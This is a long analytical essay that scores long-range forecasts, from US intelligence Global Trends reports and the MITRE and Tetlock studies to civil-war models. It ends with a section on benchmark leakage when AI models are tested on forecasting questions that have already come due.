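| 2010: North Korea is transformed and military tension on the peninsula ends | "will" | The regime survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 | Wrong | Little |
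| 2010: Saddam Hussein is gone | "will" | A US-led invasion overthrew him in 2003 | Right | Little |
| 2010: a Palestinian state exists, at least de facto | "we anticipate" | Limited self-rule and no settlement | Wrong | Some |
| 2010: no movement emerges on a global scale to threaten US interests | "will" | Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States in 2001 | Wrong | Much |
| 2015: North Korea can hit the United States with a missile | "most likely" | Satellite launch in 2012, first ICBM test in 2017 | Wrong | Some |
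| 2015: Iran can do so | "probably" | No ICBM | Wrong | Little |
| 2015: Iraq can do so | "possibly" | No ICBM | Can't be scored | Much |
| 2015: China has tens of nuclear missiles aimed at the United States, mostly mobile | "will" | 50 to 60 ICBMs, not all able to reach the US mainland | Right | Some |
| 2015: Russia has fewer than 2,500 strategic warheads | "probably" | About 1,650 under treaty counting rules | Right | Little |
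| 2015: South Africa's population falls to 38.7 million | "projected" | About 55 million | Wrong | Little |
| 2020: a pandemic spreads around the world | A possibility | Covid-19 | Can't be scored | Much |
| 2025: the international system is multipolar | "will" | Experts disagree | Unsettled | Much |
| 2025: China has the second-largest economy | "will", if trends persist | True since 2010 | Right | Little |
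| 2025: new energy technologies are not yet commercially viable and widespread | "probably" | Wind and solar made about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024 | Wrong | Some |

The Korean forecast was the plainest failure, and it fits Horowitz and Tetlock's complaint about conventional wisdom. In the same year, a CIA panel of former officials and outside experts concluded that North Korea was likely to collapse within five years, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2006). That view was reasonable, since the country was in the middle of a famine and had lost its Soviet patron. But the Council wrote that the next 15 years "will witness the transformation of North Korea", without adding "probably". It was more careful in the 2015 edition, which said that unification would consume South Korea's energies for the next 10 to 15 years, but attributed this to "knowledgeable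 observers" and described what would happen "absent unification". A reader would have concluded that unification was likely, although the Council never explicitly predicted it.

### Missiles and warheads

The missile forecasts, like the forecasts of Soviet modernization in the 1970s and 1980s, predicted weapons too early. In Global Trends 2015, the Council wrote that North Korea could have "a few to several" long-range Taepo Dong-2 missiles deployed by 2005. The missile failed on its first flight in 2006, and Pavgi reported at the end of 2014 that North Korea had still not deployed it. The Council also thought Iran might test an ICBM or a space launcher as early as 2001. In 2013 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted by Pavgi, called an Iranian ICBM a "distant prospect".

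Whether the forecast about North Korea was right depends on what counts as a missile that can hit the United States. The Council noted in 2000 that space launchers have "inherent ICBM capabilities". By that standard, the forecast came true in December 2012, when North Korea put a satellite into orbit. If only the flight of an actual ICBM counts, the forecast was two years early, a modest error over fifteen years. Iran also launched a satellite, in 2009, but its rocket was much too small to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

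Inconsistent wording also makes calibration harder to check. The Council wrote in one passage that North Korea would "most likely" be able to strike the United States, and in another that the United States "will face" ICBM threats from North Korea. A reviewer would have to choose which degree of certainty to score.

The Council hedged the Iraqi forecast with "possibly" and made all these forecasts conditional on no major political change in the countries concerned. That condition failed for Iraq when the United States invaded in 2003. The invasion also showed that Iraq had no active program to build weapons of mass destruction, so the forecast had probably started from a false picture of Iraq in 2000. A scoring rule that excludes forecasts whose conditions failed would miss that mistake.

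The forecasts about Russia and China, the two established nuclear powers, were better. Russia and the United States had been cutting their arsenals for years under treaties, and the Council correctly expected Russia to go below the treaty limits of the time because it could not afford more. The real number was about a third below the forecast ceiling of 2,500. The forecast for China is hard to check, because "tens to several tens" covers anything from about 20 to perhaps 90, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows where the missiles were aimed. It was still useful, because readers in 2000 learned from it that China would put most of its long-range missiles on trucks and submarines, where they are harder to destroy, and would not try to match the American or Russian arsenals by 2015.

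### A demographic claim made with confidence

In Global Trends 2015, the Council wrote that it could have "fairly high confidence" in its judgments about population and natural resources, and treated its political and economic judgments as more speculative. It forecast a world population of 7.2 billion in 2015, close to the actual figure of about 7.4 billion. But most of the people alive in 2015 had been alive in 2000, so any reasonable forecast of the total would have been close. The increase since 2000 is a better test. The Council expected 1.1 billion more people and there were about 1.3 billion more, so its forecast of the increase was about 15% too low.

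The forecast for South Africa was one of the least accurate in the series. The Council projected that AIDS would cut the population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million. The population instead rose to about 55 million, 42% above the forecast. Treatment explains much of the gap. HIV drugs were too expensive for most Africans in 2000, but prices then fell steeply, South Africa began providing the drugs publicly in 2004, and the United States paid for a great deal of treatment across the continent. Higher-than-expected immigration also contributed.

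This projection is the best case in the series for the argument that accuracy is the wrong measure, because governments saw projections like it and acted. The warning was not a failure in the ordinary sense, but the number was still wrong and would have badly misled anyone who had planned South African schools or housing around it. The Council could have avoided the problem by projecting what the population would be "if treatment remains unaffordable". It was more careful about Russia, whose population it said "may drop" from 146 million to "as low as" 130 to 135 million, a claim that, strictly read, could not have been wrong. The actual figure in 2015, excluding Crimea, was about 144 million.

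### Energy, and a reversal within four years

The 2025 edition appeared a few months after oil had reached almost $150 a barrel. In earlier editions, the Council had expected energy supplies to meet demand. Now it wrote that oil production outside OPEC, the cartel of major exporters, would not keep up with demand, that fewer countries would be able to expand production, and that scarcity might lead to conflict. Within a few years, American companies were extracting large amounts of oil and gas from shale. In the 2030 edition, the Council called this a "tectonic shift" that would make the United States energy independent. Adesnik points out that the Council did not acknowledge that it had reversed its position.

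The Council had also written in 2008 that new energy technologies "probably will not be commercially viable and widespread by 2025". By then, solar panels and wind turbines were both viable and widespread. The Council's analysis of individual technologies was more accurate than its conclusion. It was most pessimistic about biofuels, clean coal and hydrogen, which have done poorly, and it picked solar power, wind and batteries as the best chance of a quick and cheap transition, though it described the odds as long.

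Both energy forecasts seem to project forward the conditions of the year the Council wrote them. The price of oil had been rising for most of a decade, and solar power was still expensive. Burrows and a colleague, Jennifer Harris, returned to the subject in *Revisiting the Future* (2009), an article published five months after the report, when the price of oil had already collapsed. They expected cheap oil to delay the move away from fossil fuels.

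### The pandemic

The Council described a pandemic as possible in the 2020 edition. Treverton says the Council laid out "almost exactly what in fact occurred" in 2020, and journalists made similar remarks. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020), published when the virus was barely known, called the edition "eerily prescient in some ways, and totally off in others". The Council listed a pandemic again in the 2025 edition as an example of a possible shock.

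How much credit this forecast deserves depends on what a reader could have guessed without the report. Three influenza pandemics occurred between 1918 and 2004. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the following 16 years was a little over 40%. To improve on that, the Council would have had to give higher odds or say something about timing. Two pandemics began before the end of 2020, the first a mild one in 2009. The 2009 pandemic fit the claim that a pandemic might occur, but hardly anyone remembers it as a success for the Council.

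The description was still useful, because a government that took it seriously could have bought masks and planned for closed borders. Imagining an event in detail can help in this way even if the event is unlikely. But if a reviewer gives credit for every possibility that came true, the Council could improve its score just by listing more possibilities.

### Whether the world is multipolar

The Council's boldest claim about 2025 was that the international system "will be a global multipolar one", with several centers of power. It listed this first among its "relative certainties". Burrows writes that multipolarity had been a "taboo" subject in Washington until he and his colleagues "snuck" it into this edition.

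Nobody has settled whether the forecast of a multipolar world came true. In early 2025, the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* still treated it as an open question whether the world was "really entering an era defined by multipolarity". Many governments say it is. Measured by economic output at market exchange rates, the world looks more like it has two centers, because the United States and China each produce several times as much as any third country. Measured by nuclear arsenals, or by the willingness of countries such as India and Turkey to act independently, it has more than two.

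The Council could have made the claim testable. A footnote in the 2025 edition describes an index of national power that combines output, defense spending, population and technology. The Council could have used it to predict, for example, that at least four countries would score more than a third as high as the United States. It set no such threshold, and elsewhere in the same summary it described an "incomplete transition" to a "still-forming new order". A reviewer can therefore call the forecast wrong by quoting the firm sentence or right by quoting the softer ones.

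An early check made the forecast look better than it does now. In April 2009, Burrows and Harris thought the financial crisis had sped up the move toward multipolarity, and wondered whether America's relative economic decline would come sooner than the report had projected. But at market exchange rates, the American share of world output was higher in 2024 than in 2008, although China's share had grown far more. Burrows and Harris also suspected that the Council had been wrong to worry about the dollar, which, according to the press release, would become merely "first among equals". They have been right about the dollar so far. In 2025 it still made up more than half of the world's official currency reserves, and the euro, in second place, made up about a fifth.

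### How the tally moves

Four of the fourteen claims were right, seven were wrong, and three have no verdict. A reviewer who resolved every arguable case in the Council's favor would count eleven right, while one who resolved them all the other way would count three. The first reviewer could argue that North Korea had a space launcher in time, that the Palestinian Authority was a state of sorts, and that al-Qaeda never built a lasting anti-Western coalition, which was the other half of the 1997 sentence.

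| Claims counted | Right | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, arguable cases decided for the Council | 11 | 14 | 79% |
| All, arguable cases decided against it | 3 | 14 | 21% |
| Without the four claims that leave much room for argument | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Only the claims that leave little room | 3 | 6 | 50% |

Dropping the vague claims greatly narrows the disagreement but leaves only six claims, too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one. The percentages are also a poor guide to the series as a whole, because most of the fourteen claims were prominent or were picked out by later critics and defenders. Counting the hundreds of duller sentences would probably raise the score. In the 2025 edition, for example, the Council listed among its relative certainties that terrorism was "unlikely to disappear by 2025".

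The record on the firmest language is more worrying. Of the five claims that use a plain "will" and have a verdict, three came true, including one that depended on trends persisting. Five cases are too few to support a percentage, but a reader would reasonably take "will" to mean something close to certainty, and two failures in five is a lot. The Council's claims with "probably" did no better, with one success in three. These results suggest reading "will" in the reports as something like "this is what we expect", though they don't mean that readers should have ignored the reports.

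Scholars have done little of this work. James Wirtz and Roger George reviewed the 2025 edition and found several analytical biases in it. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), they write that experts have spent "relatively little time" on what makes such forecasts accurate or mistaken. A proper review would cover every dated sentence in an edition, not only the famous ones. The 2010 edition is short enough for a few people to review this way in a couple of weeks.

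### Whether a set of scenarios can be wrong

Burrows counts two scenarios from the 2020 edition as "home runs". One described a new caliphate, and the Islamic State proclaimed one in 2014. The other described an American president dealing with a public tired of policing the world. He admits that other scenarios "were not as prescient".

The caliphate scenario is a striking but inexact match. The Council had imagined a movement whose religious appeal spread across many countries, whereas the Islamic State conquered part of Iraq and Syria, and most Muslims rejected its claim to be a caliphate. "BRICs' Bust-Up", a scenario from the 2025 edition in which China and India come into conflict over vital resources, also matched only in part. Chinese and Indian soldiers did fight in 2020, and at least 20 Indians died, but the dispute was over a mountain border. The Council did not say whether the countries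 or the reason for the conflict was the important part of the scenario, so it is unclear whether this counts as a hit.

Across all the editions, the Council published about two dozen scenarios, each containing several events, so some of those events were bound to resemble something that happened over the next twenty years. Picking out those matches is the same method as choosing quotations from a large archive to show that the CIA foresaw the Soviet collapse.

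A single scenario can't be wrong, because it only describes something that might happen, but a set of scenarios can be wrong if its writers claim that it covers every important possibility and something outside it happens. The Council disclaimed this in 2008, writing that its four scenarios "do not cover all possible futures" and that none was "even necessarily likely". If the writers attach probabilities, including one for "none of these", a reviewer can score the set like any other forecast. For example, they might give three futures 50%, 30% and 10%, and leave 10% for everything else. If the third future happened, their forecast would score worse than one that gave all four possibilities equal odds. The Council didn't give probabilities for its scenarios in these editions.

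Reviewers can still examine what all the scenarios in a set have in common, because anything that holds in every one is in effect a forecast. Burrows criticizes the 2040 edition on these grounds. He says its five scenarios work "in an almost mechanical way" through the possible relations between China and the West. So if that relationship turns out not to be the most important feature of 2040, the whole set will have missed what was. He suggests a scenario about whether artificial intelligence will give people more or less power over their lives, which none of the five addresses. Treverton would have added "wild cards", such as the breakup of the United States, the collapse of Russia or the use of a nuclear weapon.

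The four scenarios in the 2020 edition fail this test. They described globalization driven by Asian growth, continued American dominance, a caliphate, and a spiral of fear over weapons proliferation. None centered on a financial crash or a pandemic, the two shocks that affected the most people in the period. The Council discussed a pandemic elsewhere in the report, but its analysts did not think it important enough to build a scenario around.

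Scenarios may still be useful, because their purpose is to get officials to prepare for more than one future. The natural test is whether officials who read them prepared better than those who did not, but no one seems to have tried it. Burrows is pessimistic, because he thinks the series warned early that China would insist on making its own rules and that Washington paid no attention for a decade or more.

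### The edition that never appeared

By 2025 the Council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, had drafted an eighth edition. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, rejected the draft and abolished the group. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, her team found that the draft violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to promote a political agenda that conflicted with all of the president's security priorities.

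The fact sheet gave no example of a violated standard. The complaint about priorities is also an odd criticism of analysis, because a forecast can contradict a president's priorities and be correct, and ODNI's own analytic standards require analysts to be independent of political considerations. The draft may have been slanted, but outsiders cannot tell because ODNI did not publish it.

Former officials gave the New York Times a different account. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, they said that the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda, but he was not a neutral witness either, because analysts began the draft under the administration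 he served. Climate change had been a delicate subject before. Burrows, who also used to draft the agencies' annual threat assessment, recalls that mentioning it there was "a brave undertaking during Republican administrations".

Gabbard resigned in June 2026, but ODNI has not announced a new edition. The Council still exists but is weaker. By November 2026 the CIA had resumed co-authoring only some of the Council's assessments, according to an intelligence official quoted in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). Reviving the series would take time, because each edition took months of work and normally came out around the start of a presidential term. Some of the Council's former authors now publish the Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks*, but that annual list does not replace a twenty-year forecast.

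Anyone checking the series in 2040 will still have the seven published editions, three of which have not yet reached their target years, but will have no later edition to compare with the 2040 one. Reviewers of the Soviet missile estimates could detect a bias years before the forecasts came due because the agencies kept revising them in the same direction. Successive Global Trends editions allowed the same kind of comparison for China and energy. There is also no longer a team assigned to review past editions, which the National Intelligence Council said in 2021 was part of the work on each new one.

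A reviewer could partly make up for this by deciding now how to score the three remaining editions. The most useful step would be to settle definitions, such as whether to compare the Chinese and American economies at market exchange rates, before the outcomes are known. The unpublished draft might be even more useful, because if ODNI has kept it and eventually releases it, a reviewer in the 2040s could check whether the passages Gabbard's team objected to turned out to be true.

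## Studies that score long-range forecasts with numbers

Fair-minded reviewers can disagree widely about the Global Trends claims, partly because the National Intelligence Council rarely gave odds or defined its terms. If a forecaster gives a probability for a clearly defined event with a date, reviewers who agree on what happened will get the same score. Researchers have scored very large numbers of forecasts this way when the forecasts came due within a year or so, but only a few studies cover ten years or more.

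### How to score ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance that each of ten countries will leave a treaty within ten years, and three of them do.

| Forecast | Countries | Left the treaty | Share that left | Squared errors, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.72 |

The first four columns are a calibration table, which compares the stated odds with how often the events happened. This forecaster looks well calibrated, though ten forecasts are far too few to be sure.

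The last column is used to calculate the Brier score. It shows each forecast's squared error, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). An 80% forecast has a squared error of 0.04 if the country leaves and 0.64 if it stays. The Brier score is the average of these errors, here 1.27 / 10 = 0.127. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) and some other papers use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

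The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. The curve plots correct warnings against false alarms. Pairing each of the three countries that left with each of the seven that stayed gives 21 pairs. The forecaster gave the higher probability to the country that left in 17 pairs and to the country that stayed in one, and gave equal probabilities in three. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 18.5 out of 21, or 0.88. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

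A forecaster can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains half the time, one who is certain and right every day and one who always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively. If the treaty forecaster had halved all ten probabilities, their order would be the same, so the AUC would still be 0.88, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.152.

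### Why rare events make a good score cheap

A Brier score means little unless compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions. If only 2% of the events in a set happen, answering 0% to every question earns a Brier score of 0.02, which looks superb. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same point with coins and cards. The best possible forecaster of coin tosses averages 0.25, while someone with no more skill can average about 0.07 when forecasting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace.

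A forecaster who gives every question the same answer gets an AUC of 0.5, however rare the events are. But easy questions improve the AUC as well as the Brier score. If the study includes ten more countries that nobody expected to leave the treaty, the forecaster gives each of them 0%, and they all stay, the Brier score improves from 0.127 to 0.064 and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.95, although the forecaster has shown no extra skill.

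### Turning an estimate's words into probabilities

Intelligence estimates rarely contain numerical odds, so reviewers must turn the words into numbers before scoring them. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), a paper from the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, did this for ten documents. Six were annual forecasts by the private intelligence company Stratfor, two came from the defense publisher Jane's, and two were the declassified key judgments of NIEs on Iraq's stability and on global terrorism.

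The researchers listed the future events that each document forecast, keeping close to the original wording. Several experienced readers then wrote down the probability they thought the document conveyed, regardless of their own views, and the researchers averaged the answers. Other people, who had seen neither the documents nor the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened. For example, the NIE on Iraq described outside powers as "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five readers took this to mean a probability of between 70 and 85% that outside powers would not be a major driver. One of the two judges said the forecast had turned out false, and the other could not answer.

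The judges could determine the outcomes of 144 events, and the forecasts were well calibrated. Readers had rated 34 events about 80% likely, and 28 of them (82%) happened. Of the 15 they had rated about 60% likely, seven (47%) happened. On average, the readers' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about ten percentage points. At six of the seven probability levels with enough events to check, events happened less often than the documents implied, which suggests slight overconfidence. Policy Options reported that Canadian intelligence forecasts were also very well calibrated, but tended to be underconfident.

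The documents did much worse at separating what would happen from what would not. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to fourteen documents. Events that happened had received an average inferred probability of 74%, compared with 52% for events that did not happen. For the NIE on Iraq the averages were 62% and 58%, so its wording barely helped readers tell the two apart. The researchers attributed the weak result to selection, because analysts mostly write about events that are hard to predict and that they think are likely. Of the forecasts, 61% fell between 70% and 90%. This is a fair excuse for the analysts, but the weak result still matters to their customers, who see only the forecasts that analysts select.

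The method has two weak points. First, most readers assigned probabilities years after the events, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced how they read the text. To check this, Lehner and colleagues had readers assign probabilities to three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 near the start of that year, and the calibration was about the same. Second, the judges who decided what had happened disagreed 21% of the time, but correcting for their likely errors barely changed the results. In a later study, outside analysts gave their own forecasts and then inferred probabilities from intelligence reports on the same questions, so their forecasts may well have influenced how they interpreted vague wording. The study concluded that a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies had been more accurate than the reports, but Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence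 community prediction market*.

The MITRE study cannot show whether long-range estimates are accurate, because most of the documents it used had forecasts covering about one year. The researchers scored the NIE on Iraq over two and a half years, and no forecast in the study covered as many as five. But the method would work on older NIEs, ideally with readers who don't know how events turned out. It could also help address the objection that governments act on estimates and so change the outcome. Lehner and colleagues suggest having independent judges rate whether each forecast influenced policy, then comparing the accuracy of the two groups.

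### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 25 years ahead

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from 25-year forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from a few dozen experts. They were a small part of a project in the 1980s and 1990s in which he gathered thousands of political predictions from experts, mostly for one to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the 25-year forecasts after the last came due in 2022 and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

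Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 states or groups would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Fifteen of the 47 counted as specialists on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or written on it, and nine counted as specialists on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

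The table gives their Brier scores. The first comparison is with a forecaster who always says that nothing will change, whose score equals the share of events that happened. The second is with a forecaster who knew the true average rate of change in advance and gave it as every forecast.

| Questions | Always "no change" | Always the true average rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
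| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At five years the nuclear specialists only matched the "no change" rule, although their score of 0.02 looks excellent. At 10 and 25 years they clearly beat both rules and the generalists. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues calculated an AUC over 25 years of 0.97 for the nuclear specialists and 0.89 for the generalists. So if someone picked at random one specialist forecast for a state that went on to test a weapon and one for a state that did not, the first would be higher 97% of the time.

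The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. The AUC for both groups fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25. Specialists had assigned an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Both groups still did better than either simple rule.

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on the study, thinks expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't already know. A state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know to look for them, whereas borders change in many different ways. Another reason may be that the questions ranged from Canada to China and Vietnam, and hardly anyone is an expert on all those places. An expert on Sudan may still know something useful about whether Sudan will split.

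The specialists made better nuclear forecasts than the generalists, giving higher odds to the states that went on to test weapons and lower odds to most of those that never did. Averaged over the two years, the specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75% chance of becoming nuclear powers over 25 years, while the generalists gave them 51 to 54%. For Iraq, which never tested, the specialists gave 37% and the generalists 49%. The specialists' largest error was on Iran, which they gave 52%. In 1997, when these specialists rated North Korea a likely nuclear power, the National Intelligence Council wrote that the North would be transformed within fifteen years.

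The generalists' group averages were better than their individual scores suggest. The follow-up lists averages for eleven states, and both groups put the three that tested weapons at the top, though the generalists did so by a thin margin, with Pakistan at 51% and Iraq at 49%. Much of the specialists' advantage therefore came from agreeing more with one another and giving odds further from 50%. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy in both subjects and helped most for 25-year forecasts.

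### How much the choice of questions matters

The nuclear result depends on three countries, and two of them, India and Pakistan, tested weapons in the same month of 1998. The five-year result depends on Pakistan alone, and nine of the eleven specialists from 1997 had given Pakistan a probability of at least 30%. The researchers' statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although a single test explosion could count in several of them. The difference between the groups is probably real, but its exact size is not very reliable.

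The lists also included countries that few people expected to build a bomb, such as Sweden and Brazil, which raised everyone's AUC. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists kept their advantage when only the hard cases counted. They also found that the advantage would have been slightly larger if Iran had acquired a weapon, and smaller but still present if Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had all done so.

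They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they admit to posing easy questions in a quiet period. They asked about borders only in 1997, after the Soviet Union had broken up. If they had asked in 1985 whether each of the fourteen non-Russian Soviet republics would become independent, someone who answered 0% every time would have had a perfect score after five years and the worst possible score after ten. Slow-changing subjects are predictable most of the time, and a 25-year period may or may not include one of the exceptions.

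In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if it had happened, and a single outcome can't show which group had the odds right. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a low probability to a catastrophe that then happens. In that case, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, only slightly worse than the 0.81 of one who gave it 10%. On the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is twice the second's, at 4.6 versus 2.3.

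Many people also miscalculate how probability accumulates over long periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance of happening at least once in 25 years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later figures too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the right adjustment. An analyst makes the same mistake by calling a danger "unlikely" over five years and keeping that word for 25.

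### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence because the grantmaker wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He found little he could use and gave seven reasons why.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, forecasters wrote that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise, but nobody had collected the figures needed to check them. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that reviewers found counted people from age 15, and their figures differed. Forecasters also hardly ever gave probabilities, so if they were right half the time, they could have been either badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated.

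Even a clear forecast with a known outcome may reveal little about skill. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The real figure was about 370, so the forecast was off by only 3%, but anyone who had extended the existing trend would also have come close. Muehlhauser rarely found such a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. He also thought many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their work. Few studies could show why one method beat another, and it was unclear whether results from one kind of forecast applied to another.

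Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some strange judgments, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

The Soviet missile forecasts avoid several of these problems, and a reviewer can compare them with a simple rule, such as assuming that the force will stay the same size. But the agencies did not state how likely the true number was to fall within their ranges, so when it fell outside, nobody can tell whether the agencies were overconfident or unlucky.

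Studies of technology forecasts have reached different conclusions about their accuracy. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead as successful, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Kott and Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated them quite accurate overall. Such figures depend heavily on how close a forecast must come to count as a success.

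Reviewers of individual futurists disagree too. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky reported on a check of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and found their record middling but not hopeless. In *futurist predictions*, Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their record bad. Neither result is much evidence about intelligence analysts, who usually write about narrower questions and have better information.

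### The case for scoring estimates anyway

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the agencies should score their estimates despite all this. They answer Abbot Smith's objections and argue that scoring would settle practical questions that people now debate using anecdotes. For example, some analysts think the agencies' joint review improves an NIE, while others think it waters it down. The agencies could find out by comparing scores from before and after the review. A record of every possibility analysts had considered would also show whether they had thought a surprise unlikely or had never thought of it.

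Memory is a poor substitute for a record of the original forecasts. Lehner and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that experts later remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than they really were. An analyst who gave a 60% chance to an event that then happened would tend to remember giving it at least 70%.

Stating probabilities as numbers would also make the estimates more informative. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that the US government sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Rounding the forecasts to the seven categories that intelligence analysts use made them less accurate. But most of the forecasts were about events only one to six months ahead, and nobody knows whether such fine distinctions would still improve accuracy in ten-year forecasts.

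Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some judgments, such as what a leader was thinking, can never be scored. They also warn against comparing analysts whose subjects differ in difficulty, just as nobody would compare heart surgeons with orthopedists by their patients' survival rates. Their proposal is most convincing for short-range work, where analysts can learn from their scores and try again. An analyst may make few scorable ten-year forecasts in a career, so long-range scores are more useful for judging an institution or a method than a person.

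### Where forecasters have shown skill

Apart from nuclear proliferation, the best numerical evidence comes from forecasts of civil war. Håvard Hegre and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which countries would have internal armed conflicts, using data such as population and past conflict. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* reports a test in which the model used data up to 2000 to predict conflicts in 2007 to 2009. It achieved an AUC of 0.94. With every probability above 30% counted as a warning, the model caught 79% of the conflicts and raised false alarms for 8.5% of the peaceful cases.

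That trial covered wars that had already happened. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) then checked the model's real forecasts for 2010 to 2018. They judged the forecasts reasonably accurate, and better for major wars than for minor ones, but found that the model had missed some important regional changes. Hegre was assessing his own work, though against public data. Wars also tend to continue, so someone who listed the countries already at war in 2009 would have done well too. A model can also rank countries well by risk and still give unrealistic probabilities. *Can We Predict Civil War?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that the model put the chance of war in the United States at around 10% in every year from 2010.

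Forecasters have shown measurable long-range skill at one fairly narrow task, which is identifying the countries on a list that are most at risk of a well-defined, uncommon event. They can do this 25 years ahead for nuclear tests and border changes, and about nine years ahead for civil war. Specialists have done better than other educated people only on nuclear tests. None of these studies tested forecasts of quantities, such as how many missiles a country will build, or of events that nobody had thought to list. Much of what governments want from a long-range estimate is a forecast of one of those two kinds.

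## Testing AI models on forecasts that came due decades ago

A researcher could test how well an AI model forecasts ten years ahead by asking it an old question, which would be much quicker than asking a new one and checking the answer in 2036. In 1975, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would replace over 90% of their missiles and bombers by 1985, but the true figure was under 60%. The researcher could ask a model the same question and score its answer within minutes.

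Every current language model was trained on text that runs well past 1985, including histories of the arms race and quite possibly the CIA's own 1989 evaluation of the forecast. A model that answers "about 60%" may be reproducing what was in that text instead of forecasting. Researchers call this leakage. They can avoid it by asking only about events after a model's training cutoff, the date its text ends, but those tests cover only months or a year or two.

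### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and telling the models to ignore everything after January 1, 2023. The answers to 201 questions came before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 came after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so the models really didn't know them. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets.

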